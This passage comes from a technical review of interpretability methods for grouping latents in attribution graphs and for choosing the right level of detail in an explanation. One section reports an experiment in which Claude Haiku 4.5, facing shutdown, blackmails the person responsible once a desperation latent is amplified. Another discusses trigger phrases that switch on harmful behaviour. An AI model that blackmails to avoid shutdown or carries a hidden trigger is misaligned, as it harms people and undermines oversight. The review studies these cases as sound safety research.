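With 10 million latents each, cross-layer transcoders gave paths that averaged 2.3 steps from input to output, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders at each layer. The chain of Copenhagen latents that collapsed into layer 1 is one example of this shortening.

In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so information written early becomes relatively fainter unless later layers write it again. Many of these repeated steps may therefore just be the model rewriting "Copenhagen" so that later layers can still use it. If so, merging the chain of similar latents loses little, and the analyst can still follow the chain when one latent is missing. Merging does more harm when something else joins the chain halfway, as the Denmark latents seem to do.

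Grouping by hand can cause the same loss. The group-level graph has no edges between members of a group, so a seven-step chain inside one group disappears. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels such as "harmful request" combine latents that have different functions at different depths.

The researchers suspect this because of their findings in arithmetic, where they could plot each latent's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For $36+59$, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some latents for the last digits and others for the rough size of the numbers. When the researchers reversed the sign of the latents for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed as if the model were adding 9 to 9, but the tens digit stayed the same. A single group called "36" would have hidden that the model handles the last digit and the rough size separately. Even in arithmetic,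 the researchers had mislabelled several latents when they relied on text examples alone. For instance, they had mistaken a latent for "6 plus 9" for one that meant "the sum ends in 5".

Groups are also hard to reuse across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower latents. A "say during" group would therefore need different members for different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs contain the same step.

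### Grouping by causes and effects

Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to group nodes without human judgement. It compares nodes by their input and output profiles. The input profile lists how much of a node's activation comes from each input token, and the output profile lists how much the node contributes to each of the most likely next tokens.

For nodes $i$ and $j$ on prompt $c$, let $p_{ij}^{(c)}$ be the cosine similarity of their input profiles and $q_{ij}^{(c)}$ that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. If $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts on which both nodes are in the circuit, their overall similarity is

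$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c\in C_{ij}}\frac{2\,p_{ij}^{(c)}\,q_{ij}^{(c)}}{p_{ij}^{(c)}+q_{ij}^{(c)}},$$

or zero if they never appear together. The fraction is a harmonic mean, which is low when either similarity is low. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. If one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, the output similarity is negative and the score is zero.

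Spectral clustering then turns the similarities into groups. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$, the program computes

$$L=I-D^{-1/2}SD^{-1/2},$$

takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the nodes, and sorts nearby nodes into $k$ clusters. The analyst chooses $k$. The result is also a flat list, unlike the tree that Saito and Shao build by repeatedly cutting a graph in two. Raising $k$ from 16 to 64 can rearrange the groups instead of just subdividing them.

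Arora and colleagues compared 16 and 64 groups on questions about state capitals. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. Both scores are low, so the neurons don't form clearly separated groups at either resolution.

The 64 groups cover questions about many states, so plenty of them have labels unrelated to Dallas, such as "Las Vegas Nevada". This may be why the method still put Dallas and Texas together. It also made two groups that both depend on the word "capital" and promote the first token of a capital city's name. On the Dallas question, ablating one made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%, while ablating the other only lowered "Austin" from 96.5% to 87.9%. The same value of $k$ was therefore too coarse to separate Dallas from Texas and possibly too fine for the "capital" step.

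ADAG can also find groups that suppress the answer. Ablating one labelled "not[southern capitals]" raised the probability of "Austin" to 98.4%. A language model writes the labels. On eight handmade groups, its descriptions predicted input profiles about as well as an expert's descriptions did, and predicted output profiles better.

Neither profile includes the node's layer, so a neuron in layer 5 and another in layer 25 will be grouped together if the same tokens drive them and they promote the same answers, even if one acts through the other.

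### Grouping by responses to test prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group latents by how they respond to a few extra prompts. Their method works as follows:

1. Trace a prompt and keep the latents that account for 95% of the influence on the output.
2. Have a language model write four or five similar prompts, each about one concept in the original, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
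3. Record where each latent fires most strongly on each prompt.
4. Give each latent one of four roles according to fixed thresholds.
5. Name it after the word it detects or promotes, and merge latents with the same role and name.

The roles are detecting one particular word, detecting several related words, firing diffusely across a relationship, and promoting a word that is about to come. The extra prompts help distinguish these roles. For example, one latent in layer 20 fires on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looks like a detector for that word. On the other prompts it also fires on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the method labels it "Say (capital)".

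In Gemma 2 2B, the Dallas graph had 1,182 latents, and the method sorted 458 of them into eight groups. A public, hand-annotated version used 21 latents in five groups. The automatic groups carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 30% for the manual ones. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which looks for the parts of a graph that hold factual knowledge, adopts the same grouping procedure.

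Four roles may be too few, and Birardi and Paulo describe them as a deliberate coarse-graining. When they clustered about 8,000 latents by the same measurements without using their rules, three standard criteria gave 8, 10 and 13 as the best number of clusters. The final number of groups isn't fixed at four, though, because each role can have many names.

Unlike ADAG, this method uses a latent's layer to help assign its role. A latent can get the role of promoting a word only from layer 7 onwards, and one in the first four layers that fits no earlier rule counts as a word detector. These cut-offs come from experience with this 26-layer model and would need checking on another. The method then merges latents that have the same role and name, however many layers apart they are.

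Groups near the input were also easier to reuse. On average, the graphs for two states shared 54% of their latents in early layers but 29% in late ones, where more of the latents concern a particular answer.

### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues asked whether a language model could group latents from written descriptions alone. GPT-5 mini first describes each latent based on the tokens it promotes and five texts that activate it. It then sorts the 50 most influential latents into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and cleans up the result. Annotating a graph this way costs about 5 to 60 cents, whereas doing it by hand can take a researcher one to two hours.

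For 100 prompts that asked for the capital of the state or country containing a place, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained the relevant latents, but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them. In the third, the pruned graph contained no relevant latents. This is a good result, but the task is favourable because GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and can easily work out that Dallas is in Texas.

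On 15 other graphs, the method made about eight groups whether it sorted 88 latents or 208. This consistency largely reflects the method's instructions rather than a natural number of steps in the circuits. When the language model assigns latents outside the first 50, it is instructed to create new groups only rarely. The clean-up stage then merges and drops groups. Without that stage, the larger set would have produced 11.1 groups. The resolution is therefore also set by hand, though less visibly than in ADAG.

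The method had a more serious problem with arithmetic. On about 200 addition prompts, it produced 1,885 groups, and only 12 had names describing a step in addition. Most named a digit or symbol in the prompt, and others were as vague as "year digits". None of the graphs Patel and colleagues show has a group for carrying or for estimating the size of the sum. Earlier work had found such structure mainly in other models, so its absence here could partly reflect Gemma 2 2B or its transcoders. But the descriptions are also a likely cause, since Ameisen and colleagues often mislabelled arithmetic latents from text examples.

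These groups nevertheless did well on a standard test. Given a group's description, a language model picked the group's one member out of ten latents 87% of the time. Such a score doesn't show that a group helps explain the model's computation, a conclusion Patel and colleagues also draw. For example, a group of latents that all fire on the digit 4 is coherent and easy to recognise, even if it explains nothing about how the model adds.

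The method does not use a latent's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges to other latents. It can therefore group a Texas latent that fires on "Dallas" in an early layer with one that fires on "is" in a late layer, even though the first may cause the second to fire.

| Method | Basis for grouping | What sets the number of groups | Use of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | the tokens that drive a node and the outputs it promotes | the analyst chooses $k$ | none |
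| Probe prompting | role and name, from responses to extra prompts | thresholds and the variety of names | fixed cut-offs for some roles |
| Language-model annotation | written descriptions | a language model following instructions | none |

### Does steering a group test the grouping?

Researchers usually justify a supernode by ablating or steering it and measuring how the output changes. Suppose four latents contribute to the logit of "Austin". Two concern Dallas and two concern capitals, and in each pair one latent contributes 3 and the other 1. If we group them by topic, ablating either group lowers the logit by 4. If we instead group the stronger Dallas latent with the weaker capital latent, and the other two together, ablating either group still lowers the logit by 4. The experiment shows that the latents matter, but it doesn't distinguish the grouping by topic from the mixed one.

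Some intervention results look like confirmation but are nearly guaranteed. When attention is frozen, a direct edge in an attribution graph records a linear effect, which the intervention then reproduces. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the informative effects are further downstream. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, inhibiting A will weaken B almost automatically, so the real test is whether C weakens too.

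The kind of error a model makes tells us more than the size of the drop. In ADAG's Dallas experiment, the model still named the right state without one of the "capital" groups. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, it shifted towards "Atlanta", the capital of the wrong state, and "Oklahoma", which may be the start of "Oklahoma City". The mistakes would be unlikely to differ this much if the two groups mixed the state and capital steps together.

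Birardi and Paulo tested this idea by ablating the groups for one answer, amplifying the corresponding groups from another prompt, and checking whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. As a control, they did the same with random latents from outside all the relevant groups, matching the number of latents in each layer. The table shows how often the old answer disappeared and how often the new one appeared.

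| Question | Old answer gone, labelled groups | Old answer gone, random latents | New answer given, labelled groups | New answer given, random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 92.8% | 84.1% | 31.4% | 0.7% |
| Author who created a character | 64.4% | 85.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 64.4% | 84.8% | 23.5% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter | 37.8% | 68.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

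Random latents removed the old answer better than the labelled groups did in three of the four cases, so suppressing an answer is very weak evidence for a label. Random latents almost never produced the new answer, even though the researchers took the best of three random sets and searched for the best steering strength. The labelled groups in this table did not get that search. With a similar search and a free choice of which groups to steer, the labelled groups succeeded on 72.8% of the state capitals, compared with 4.2% for latents chosen only for their high influence in the graph.

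This control shows that the labelled latents carry information about the new answer, but not quite that they are in the right groups, because the random latents came from outside the groups. A stricter control keeps the same latents and shuffles their labels. Birardi and Paulo did this with the hand-annotated Dallas graph, trying to change the model's answer from each of the other 49 states' capitals to Austin. Steering with the original groups worked for 38 states; with the shuffled groups, it worked for none. This is the most direct evidence that the grouping itself matters, but it comes from a single graph. The latents steered under the shuffled labels also had, on average, less than a third as much influence as those steered under the original labels.

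Steering groups together also tests how finely features should be grouped. For state capitals, steering the state and capital groups together produced the new answer 43.6% of the time, but adding the city group reduced this to 31.5%. For books, adding the character group to the book and author groups reduced the success rate from 66.7% to 5.6%. An analyst who had merged all three into one group about the new answer would have had a much less effective explanation without knowing why.

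The same approach could show whether a group should span many layers. For example, the "state" neurons in Llama's Dallas circuit are spread across many layers. An analyst could steer the early ones while holding the late ones fixed, and then do the reverse. If both interventions changed the later groups and the answer in the same way, merging the early and late neurons would lose little. If only steering the late neurons had an effect, the early ones would probably belong in a separate step.

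## What makes one resolution better than another?

A steering experiment tests a grouping by one result, such as whether the model names the intended capital. The same grouping may do badly on another test, so an analyst choosing among many dictionaries and groupings needs a more general standard. The activations don't determine the choice, because sparse features are only one way to decompose them, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out. Researchers have proposed that a good explanation should be short, respond to interventions as the model does, account for a stated share of the model's performance, or omit only what could not change the result much. These criteria can favour different resolutions.

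### The shortest description

The minimum description length principle treats an explanation as a message that lets someone else reconstruct the data. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, choose the model $M$ that minimises the number of bits

$$L(y,M) = -\log_2 P(y\mid M)\;-\;\log_2 P(M),$$

where $y$ is the data. The second term is the cost of stating the model, and the first is the cost of stating the data to someone who already has the model. A model that is too simple makes the data expensive to state, while one that is too elaborate is expensive itself. In their work on images, the model consists of a dictionary and the entries active in each small patch. Earlier methods left the analyst to tune the dictionary's size and the number of active entries by hand. Counting bits determines both, and the best number of active entries can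 differ from patch to patch.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the same idea to SAEs. Their message also has two parts: the latents' strengths for each activation, and the decoder that turns those strengths back into activations. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough data its cost per activation becomes negligible. If an SAE has $D$ latents, of which $L_0$ are active, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the remaining cost is at most about

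$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D).$$

The term $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to specify which latent is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues select the SAE that needs the fewest bits among those with error below some tolerance $\varepsilon$.

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 active latents and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. Another alternative is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with one entry active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this, but it multiplies the 7 bits for strength by the 1,999 bits needed to name the entry. The formula adds them, which gives 2,006 bits, still more than the SAE needs. The comparison is rough because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the alternatives are exact.

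Under the formula, doubling the GPT-2 dictionary adds one bit for each active latent, so the larger dictionary is worthwhile only if it reaches the same error with 62 active latents instead of 65.

Ayonrinde and colleagues ran the full selection on images of handwritten digits, training SAEs of many widths to the same error. Narrow dictionaries learned dots and small fragments, and very wide ones learned something close to whole digits. An intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents were strokes that several digits share. People would probably choose strokes too, which is encouraging. But the images are small and simple, and we can't infer from this experiment which dictionary size the criterion would select at any layer of a language model.

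Description length and sparsity can rank dictionaries differently when some latents merge features. Suppose 10% of pictures contain something blue and 10% contain a square. One dictionary has a latent for each property. Another has three latents, for "blue square", "blue but not square" and "square but not blue". If each latent is either on or off, encoding its state takes an average of $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits, where $p$ is the fraction of pictures in which it is on.

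| | Blue squares in 1% of pictures | Blue squares in 8% of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Two latents, average number active | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Three latents, average number active | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Two latents, bits per picture | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Three latents, bits per picture | 0.954 | 0.685 |

Using three latents gives a sparser representation in both cases, but it gives a shorter description only when blue squares are common enough to justify a separate latent.

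General features also do better when judged by description length. Suppose 10% of texts mention an animal, and half of those animals are birds. With separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", each text takes 0.573 bits on average. If the SAE instead encodes whether there is an animal and, if so, whether it is a bird, each text takes 0.569 bits. The difference is small, but Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchical code is always shorter. Sparsity favours the separate latents because only one of them is active at a time, which is the incentive behind absorption.

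A short description can still be hard to understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to read. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people be able to understand each latent without knowing which others are active.

The analyst also has to decide whether to describe the model's weights or its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weight matrices into simple pieces and look for the few that each input needs. This gives a short description of the weights in use, which may have a different resolution from a short description of the activations.

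The criterion leaves the choice of tolerance $\varepsilon$ to the researcher. Reconstruction error and prediction loss can peak at different layers, as they did in Pythia-70m, so each layer's dictionary size may depend on which of the two the tolerance applies to.

### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction concerns what happens when someone changes the model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, start with a detailed model $L$, which may have a variable for every neuron, and a coarse model $H$ with only a few variables. An alignment assigns each coarse variable its own set of detailed variables, with no overlaps, and a rule for reading the coarse value from them. It may leave some detailed variables out. The alignment gives a function $\tau$ that translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and a function $\omega$ that translates interventions. The coarse model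 is a faithful simplification if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate. $L_i$ is the detailed model under that intervention, and Solve gives the resulting values of all its variables. In other words, intervening on the neurons and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the coarse model.

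Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of three operations: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. The first two correspond to pruning and grouping a circuit's nodes. Merging values determines how finely we describe what a node does. They illustrate value merging with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that crimson caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. "Red" is a better resolution for explaining this behaviour.

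An interchange intervention tests a proposed alignment by running the network on a base input while replacing some activations with the values they have on a different input, the source. Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The coarse algorithm has variables $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ for whether the first and second pairs match, respectively, and outputs whether $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are equal.

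We can work through this in a network smaller than theirs. Let a triangle be 1, a square 2 and a pentagon 4, and call the pairs $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$. The network has four neurons:

$$p=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\quad q=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\quad r=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d),\quad s=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c).$$

It answers False if $|(p+q)-(r+s)|>0.9\,(p+q+r+s)$ and True otherwise. Suppose we think that $p$ and $q$ together represent $Y_1$, while $r$ and $s$ represent $Y_2$.

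1. The base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only $s$ is active, with a value of 1, and the network answers False.
2. The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Its second pair matches, so $r$ and $s$ are both 0.
3. Run the base input again with $r$ and $s$ set to 0. All four neurons are now 0, and the network answers True.
4. In the coarse algorithm, keep $Y_1$ = True from the base and take $Y_2$ = True from the source. The algorithm also answers True.

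Suppose we wrongly assigned $Y_2$ to $s$ alone. If the base input ends with square, triangle, $r$ is 1 and $s$ is already 0. Replacing $s$ with the source's 0 changes nothing, so the network still outputs False while the algorithm predicts True.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Over all combinations of base and source inputs, it is 100% for the right grouping and 67% for the wrong one, only 11 points above the 56% that replacing no neurons would give. Unlike an ablation that only lowers the right answer's logit, this test can distinguish a sensible grouping from a mixed one.

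Real networks spread variables over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations before exchanging parts of them, then transform them back. They mostly restrict themselves to linear transformations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, if the transformation can be any invertible function, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, flexible transformations reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

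A high score is therefore good evidence only when the transformation is restricted. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some reason to accept a restriction to linear transformations, since it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues are less comfortable with this restriction and cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

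Even with a suitable restriction, causal abstraction excludes bad groupings but doesn't determine which level of detail to use. Both the network itself and a model with no steps between input and output are perfect abstractions of the network. A faithful simplification of a faithful simplification is still faithful to the network, so the analyst may have to choose among a series of valid explanations, from fine to coarse.

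### The same mechanism, but at which level?

Two neuron circuits can differ and still be identical at the level of blocks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use definitions that depend on the level. They define an interpretation as a coarse causal model that abstracts a circuit and whose output differs from the circuit's by at most $\eta$. The analyst must first choose the coarse model's variables, so every interpretation belongs to a particular level. They argue that defining equivalence without a level leads to pathological results.

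Two interpretations count as equivalent if the same networks implement both. In practice, the test is the distance between the two sets of implementations, which is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other. If this distance is below $\varepsilon$, the interpretations are approximately equivalent.

They also define an interpretation's compression, $\kappa$, as the largest distance between any two of its implementations. A coarser interpretation generally fits more varied networks, so its $\kappa$ is larger. Their upper bound on the distance between interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$ has the form

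$$d(A_1,A_2)\;\le\;\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+\text{error terms},$$

where $d_{\text{repr}}$ measures how poorly a linear map converts one network's internal representations into the other's. For very coarse interpretations, the $\kappa$ terms can be so large that similar representations guarantee almost nothing.

The main test with known answers used six interpretations, each a hand-written method for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 networks for each and used the networks' representations to score how hard the interpretations were to tell apart, with a score near 1 meaning very hard. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. An analyst could treat the four sorting methods as one if the only question is whether a network sorts, but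 not if it matters whether the network sorts upwards or downwards.

The method also distinguished GPT-2 from the Pythia models on indirect object identification. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. But the method created the alternative implementations by altering components outside a known circuit, so the analyst has to find the circuit, at some resolution, before making the comparison.

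### How much of the loss should an explanation cover?

The blog post *Dmitry’s Koan* argues that nobody can interpret a neural network outright, only interpret it at a given scale of precision. Its example is a table of which words tend to follow the previous two or three. Such a table explains most of the improvement in prediction loss between an untrained model and a large Llama model. If $L_0$ is the untrained model's loss, $L_1$ the trained model's and $L_E$ the loss of the explanation when it makes the predictions itself, we can write the share it explains as

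$$\frac{L_0-L_E}{L_0-L_1}.$$

With losses of 11, 2 and 4, the share is $(11-4)/(11-2) = 7/9$, or 78%. But the table predicts text worse than even a small transformer does, so the remaining 22% includes nearly everything that makes the large model interesting. An explanation that reached 100% would have to include every accidental detail the model picked up in training.

The analyst has to decide how general a behaviour must be to belong in an explanation. A natural compromise is to include whatever helps the model on text it hasn't seen, which excludes examples it has merely memorised, but the post argues that this isn't enough. A passage of obscure fan fiction may occur a few dozen times on the internet and so appear in both the training and test text. A circuit that memorises the passage then improves the test loss, but hardly anyone would want it in an explanation of how the model works.

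The post suggests using weaker versions of the same model to set the precision. For example, an analyst could choose a target loss, find the training checkpoint with that loss, and run the interpretability experiment on it. A circuit that is already present at a high loss belongs to a coarse account of the model, while one that appears later belongs to a finer one. This works only if neighbouring checkpoints use similar circuits. It can also take a lot of compute, and developers often don't release the checkpoints.

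Stating the precision makes explanations easier to compare, because a simple account of 78% of the loss and a complicated account of 99% answer different questions. But the loss doesn't show which precision is worth having. It is also an awkward measure for a circuit that concerns a single behaviour. For example, the Dallas circuit may be a good explanation of "Austin", but it explains almost none of a model's loss on ordinary text.

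### What can the discarded detail do?

Physicists face a similar problem when they describe a magnet without tracking every atom. Their method, renormalisation, replaces each small group of atoms with its average, works out how these averages interact, and repeats. Some quantities grow in importance as the scale gets coarser, and physicists call these relevant. Others shrink and can eventually be ignored.

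Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for neural networks in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. The analyst would supply a set of features, a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, and an observable with an error budget. The observable is whatever the explanation must get right, such as performance on a task or a measure of harmful behaviour. The procedure would return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance to that observable, and a bound on the influence of everything else.

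The property they most want is separation of scales, which means that fine details can vary without much changing the coarse behaviour. If $h$ is the model's state, $X$ the observable and $u$ a disturbance confined to the discarded directions, we can write the requirement as

$$|X(h+u)-X(h)|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every permitted } u .$$

This condition must hold in every case, so it is much stronger than a small average error. The bound is easy to compute for a linear observable $X=w\cdot h$. If the part of $w$ in the discarded directions has length 0.02 and $u$ has length at most 5, then $X$ can change by at most $0.02 \times 5 = 0.1$. A useful bound is harder to get for a deep network because each layer may enlarge a disturbance. If we know only that each of 20 layers can at most double it, the bound grows by a factor of more than a million and is too large to be useful.

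Greenspan and colleagues propose a toy model to develop the theory and a general tool for real networks, but leave both to future work. Physicists have proved separation of scales for many idealised systems, and the existing theory for neural networks mostly concerns simplified cases, such as infinitely wide networks or artificial data with a known hierarchy. Greenspan and colleagues derive no bound of this kind for a trained language model, and they acknowledge that guarantees from idealised cases may weaken in real ones.

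They also don't know what the scale should be. They compare the splitting of a "scientist" latent into Einstein and Turing to a change of scale in physics, but they don't regard dictionary size as the scale. So training a series of larger dictionaries wouldn't be renormalisation, even if each had narrower latents than the last.

Bushnaq and colleagues take a more practical step towards testing the worst case. They train their decomposition so that the pieces of weight matrix an input doesn't need can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output much. During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging combination. They did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Searching for the most damaging combination is a harder test than ablating everything outside a circuit at once, though the adversary can miss damaging combinations.

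### Two latents that look alike

Researchers at Anthropic describe a case in which these criteria conflict. They found several latents related to desperation that fired on similar texts and promoted similar words. They tested these latents in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has an opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses. Amplifying one of the latents made it blackmail the person, but amplifying any of the others did not. The latent that led to blackmail fed into later latents about acting on desperation, while the others fed into latents about discussing it.

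Suppose an analyst is deciding whether to merge the effective latent with one of the others into a single "desperation" node.

| Criterion | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | merge | the message no longer has to state which latent fired |
| Share of the loss | merge | the distinction barely affects predictions on ordinary text |
| Causal abstraction, if the output is the text's topic | probably merge | both latents indicate desperation |
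| Causal abstraction, if the output is whether the model blackmails | keep separate | the same "desperation" value can lead to different actions |
| Separation of scales, with blackmail as the observable | keep separate | the discarded difference can change the observable |

If one latent fires on ten tokens in a million and the other on one, merging them saves only about 5 bits per million tokens. But the description-length criterion favors any merge that saves bits and keeps the error within tolerance, and merging two latents with similar directions may well do that.

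Whether to keep the nodes separate also depends on which interventions we allow. An interchange intervention uses only activations that some real input produces, whereas the researchers directly increased the latent's strength. If no ordinary prompt activates it that strongly, the merged node might pass every interchange test. The experiment shows that the latent can cause blackmail, but not that it does so in normal use.

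The problem also arises with harmless behaviour. The same researchers found two latents for "green". Inhibiting one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass to "Red", and inhibiting the other changed its hexadecimal code for green to the code for blue. A single "green" node would be too coarse to explain either answer.

### Rare features

A feature can matter a great deal and still barely affect the average loss. If a latent fires on one token in a million and dropping it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by 0.000005. Tigges and colleagues' neuron ablations raised the loss by 2.9%, which would be 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2. An analyst who accepted that increase could drop more than 11,000 such latents, if their effects add up.

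The average weights each input by how often it occurs, but a safety analyst may care more about how much harm an input can do. If the latent detects a phrase that switches on a harmful behaviour, anyone who knows the phrase can make the latent fire every time.

Minimising description length can also mean dropping the rare latent when space is limited. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* considers an SAE with room for one more latent, for either a rarely used direction or a combination of two existing features. In the earlier example, a latent for common blue squares saved about 0.25 bits per picture. Suppose the message also includes the reconstruction error, and a rare latent saves 500 bits whenever it fires. If it fires once per million tokens, it saves only 0.0005 bits per token on average.

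With unlimited space, adding a rare latent can shorten the total description, given enough data. In GPT-2, storing a new decoder direction at 8 bits per number takes 6,144 bits. The latent would save that many bits after 13 firings, or roughly 13 million tokens. With less data, the shortest description leaves the latent out.

Average intervention tests have the same weakness. If one input in a million contains the phrase, a random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing it. Geiger and colleagues' framework also lets an analyst score an explanation by its largest error instead of its average error, as Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2019. This score would expose the missing latent, but only if someone could find the right input or bound the error without it. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversary doesn't solve this problem, because it selects which pieces to ablate but not which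 text the model reads.

In renormalisation, a detail is called dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks as the description gets coarser but still decisively affects large-scale behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues list such features among the ways their approach could fail, and conclude that the choice of observable matters a great deal. For the harmful phrase, the analyst could measure the behaviour on prompts where one token in ten is the trigger. Dropping the latent would then raise the average loss by 0.5, far above the earlier tolerance of 0.058. But someone would have to suspect the phrase in advance to build such a set of prompts.

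## Can best-basis selection be applied across a model's layers?

Best-basis selection seems like a natural way to set each layer's resolution, but the edges between layers complicate it. Some dictionaries already place general latents above specific ones, which gives the search a tree, and description length or a similar criterion can serve as the cost function. However, the number of edges in a circuit depends on how finely the analyst divides the features at both ends.

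### Two layers and the edges between them

An example with made-up values for the cost function shows the problem. Suppose layer A represents US states and layer B represents their capitals. In each layer, the analyst can use one general node ("a US state", "a state capital") or two specific nodes ("Texas" and "Georgia", "Austin" and "Atlanta"). In layer A, the cost function is 3.0 for the general node and 2.8 for the specific ones. In layer B, it is 2.0 for the general node and 2.6 for the specific ones. If edges are left out of the cost function, its minimum is at the specific nodes in A and the general node in B.

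Now suppose each edge adds 1 to the total. Two general nodes have one edge between them. Every other combination has two edges, because either a general node connects to both specific ones or Texas connects to Austin and Georgia to Atlanta.

| Layer A | Layer B | Cost of the layers | Cost of the edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coarse | coarse | 5.0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| fine | coarse | 4.8 | 2 | 6.8 |
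| coarse | fine | 5.6 | 2 | 7.6 |
| fine | fine | 5.4 | 2 | 7.4 |

Choosing each layer's resolution separately gives a total cost of 6.8, while the best joint choice gives 6.0. Splitting layer A lowers the cost within that layer by 0.2, but it adds an edge only if layer B is coarse. Layer A's contribution to the total therefore depends on the choice for B, so the search cannot evaluate A separately, and the total lacks the additivity that Coifman and Wickerhauser's proof relies on.

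The answer also depends on the penalty for each edge. With a penalty of $e$, fine-then-coarse totals $4.8+2e$ and coarse in both layers totals $5.0+e$, so the coarse description has the lower total whenever $e$ is above 0.2. An analyst who wants a readable diagram might set a high penalty and get coarser layers as a result.

Real circuits show a related dependence. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) built circuits from the latents of a cross-layer transcoder. When it took interactions between latents into account, 50 latents reproduced the model's behaviour as well as 75 did without that step. Its explanation is that latents with different roles, such as one for spelling in an early layer and one for meaning in a later layer, have to be kept together. If so, we can't calculate a circuit's value by adding up separate values for its nodes.

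### An exact search for a chain of layers

Edges are manageable if each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Suppose there are $L$ layers with $K$ possible descriptions each. Let $c_\ell(k)$ be the cost of description $k$ at layer $\ell$, and let $e_\ell(j,k)$ be the cost of the edges when the previous layer uses description $j$. For each $k$, we can compute the lowest total cost of all layers up to $\ell$, given that layer $\ell$ uses $k$:

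$$m_1(k)=c_1(k),\qquad m_\ell(k)=c_\ell(k)+\min_j\big[m_{\ell-1}(j)+e_\ell(j,k)\big].$$

The smallest value at the last layer is the lowest possible total, and tracing back through the choices of $j$ gives every layer's description. Computer scientists call this method dynamic programming. In the example, layer A starts with 3.0 for coarse and 2.8 for fine. A coarse layer B then gives

$$2.0+\min(3.0+1,\;2.8+2)=6.0,$$

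and a fine layer B gives $2.6+\min(3.0+2,\;2.8+2)=7.4$. The method finds the right answer because it keeps the coarse option for A, even though that option is more expensive until we count the edges.

This takes about $L\times K^2$ steps. With three descriptions per layer, the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B take 25 × 9 = 225 steps. The method is exact because the earlier layers affect the later layers' costs only through the description at layer $\ell$.

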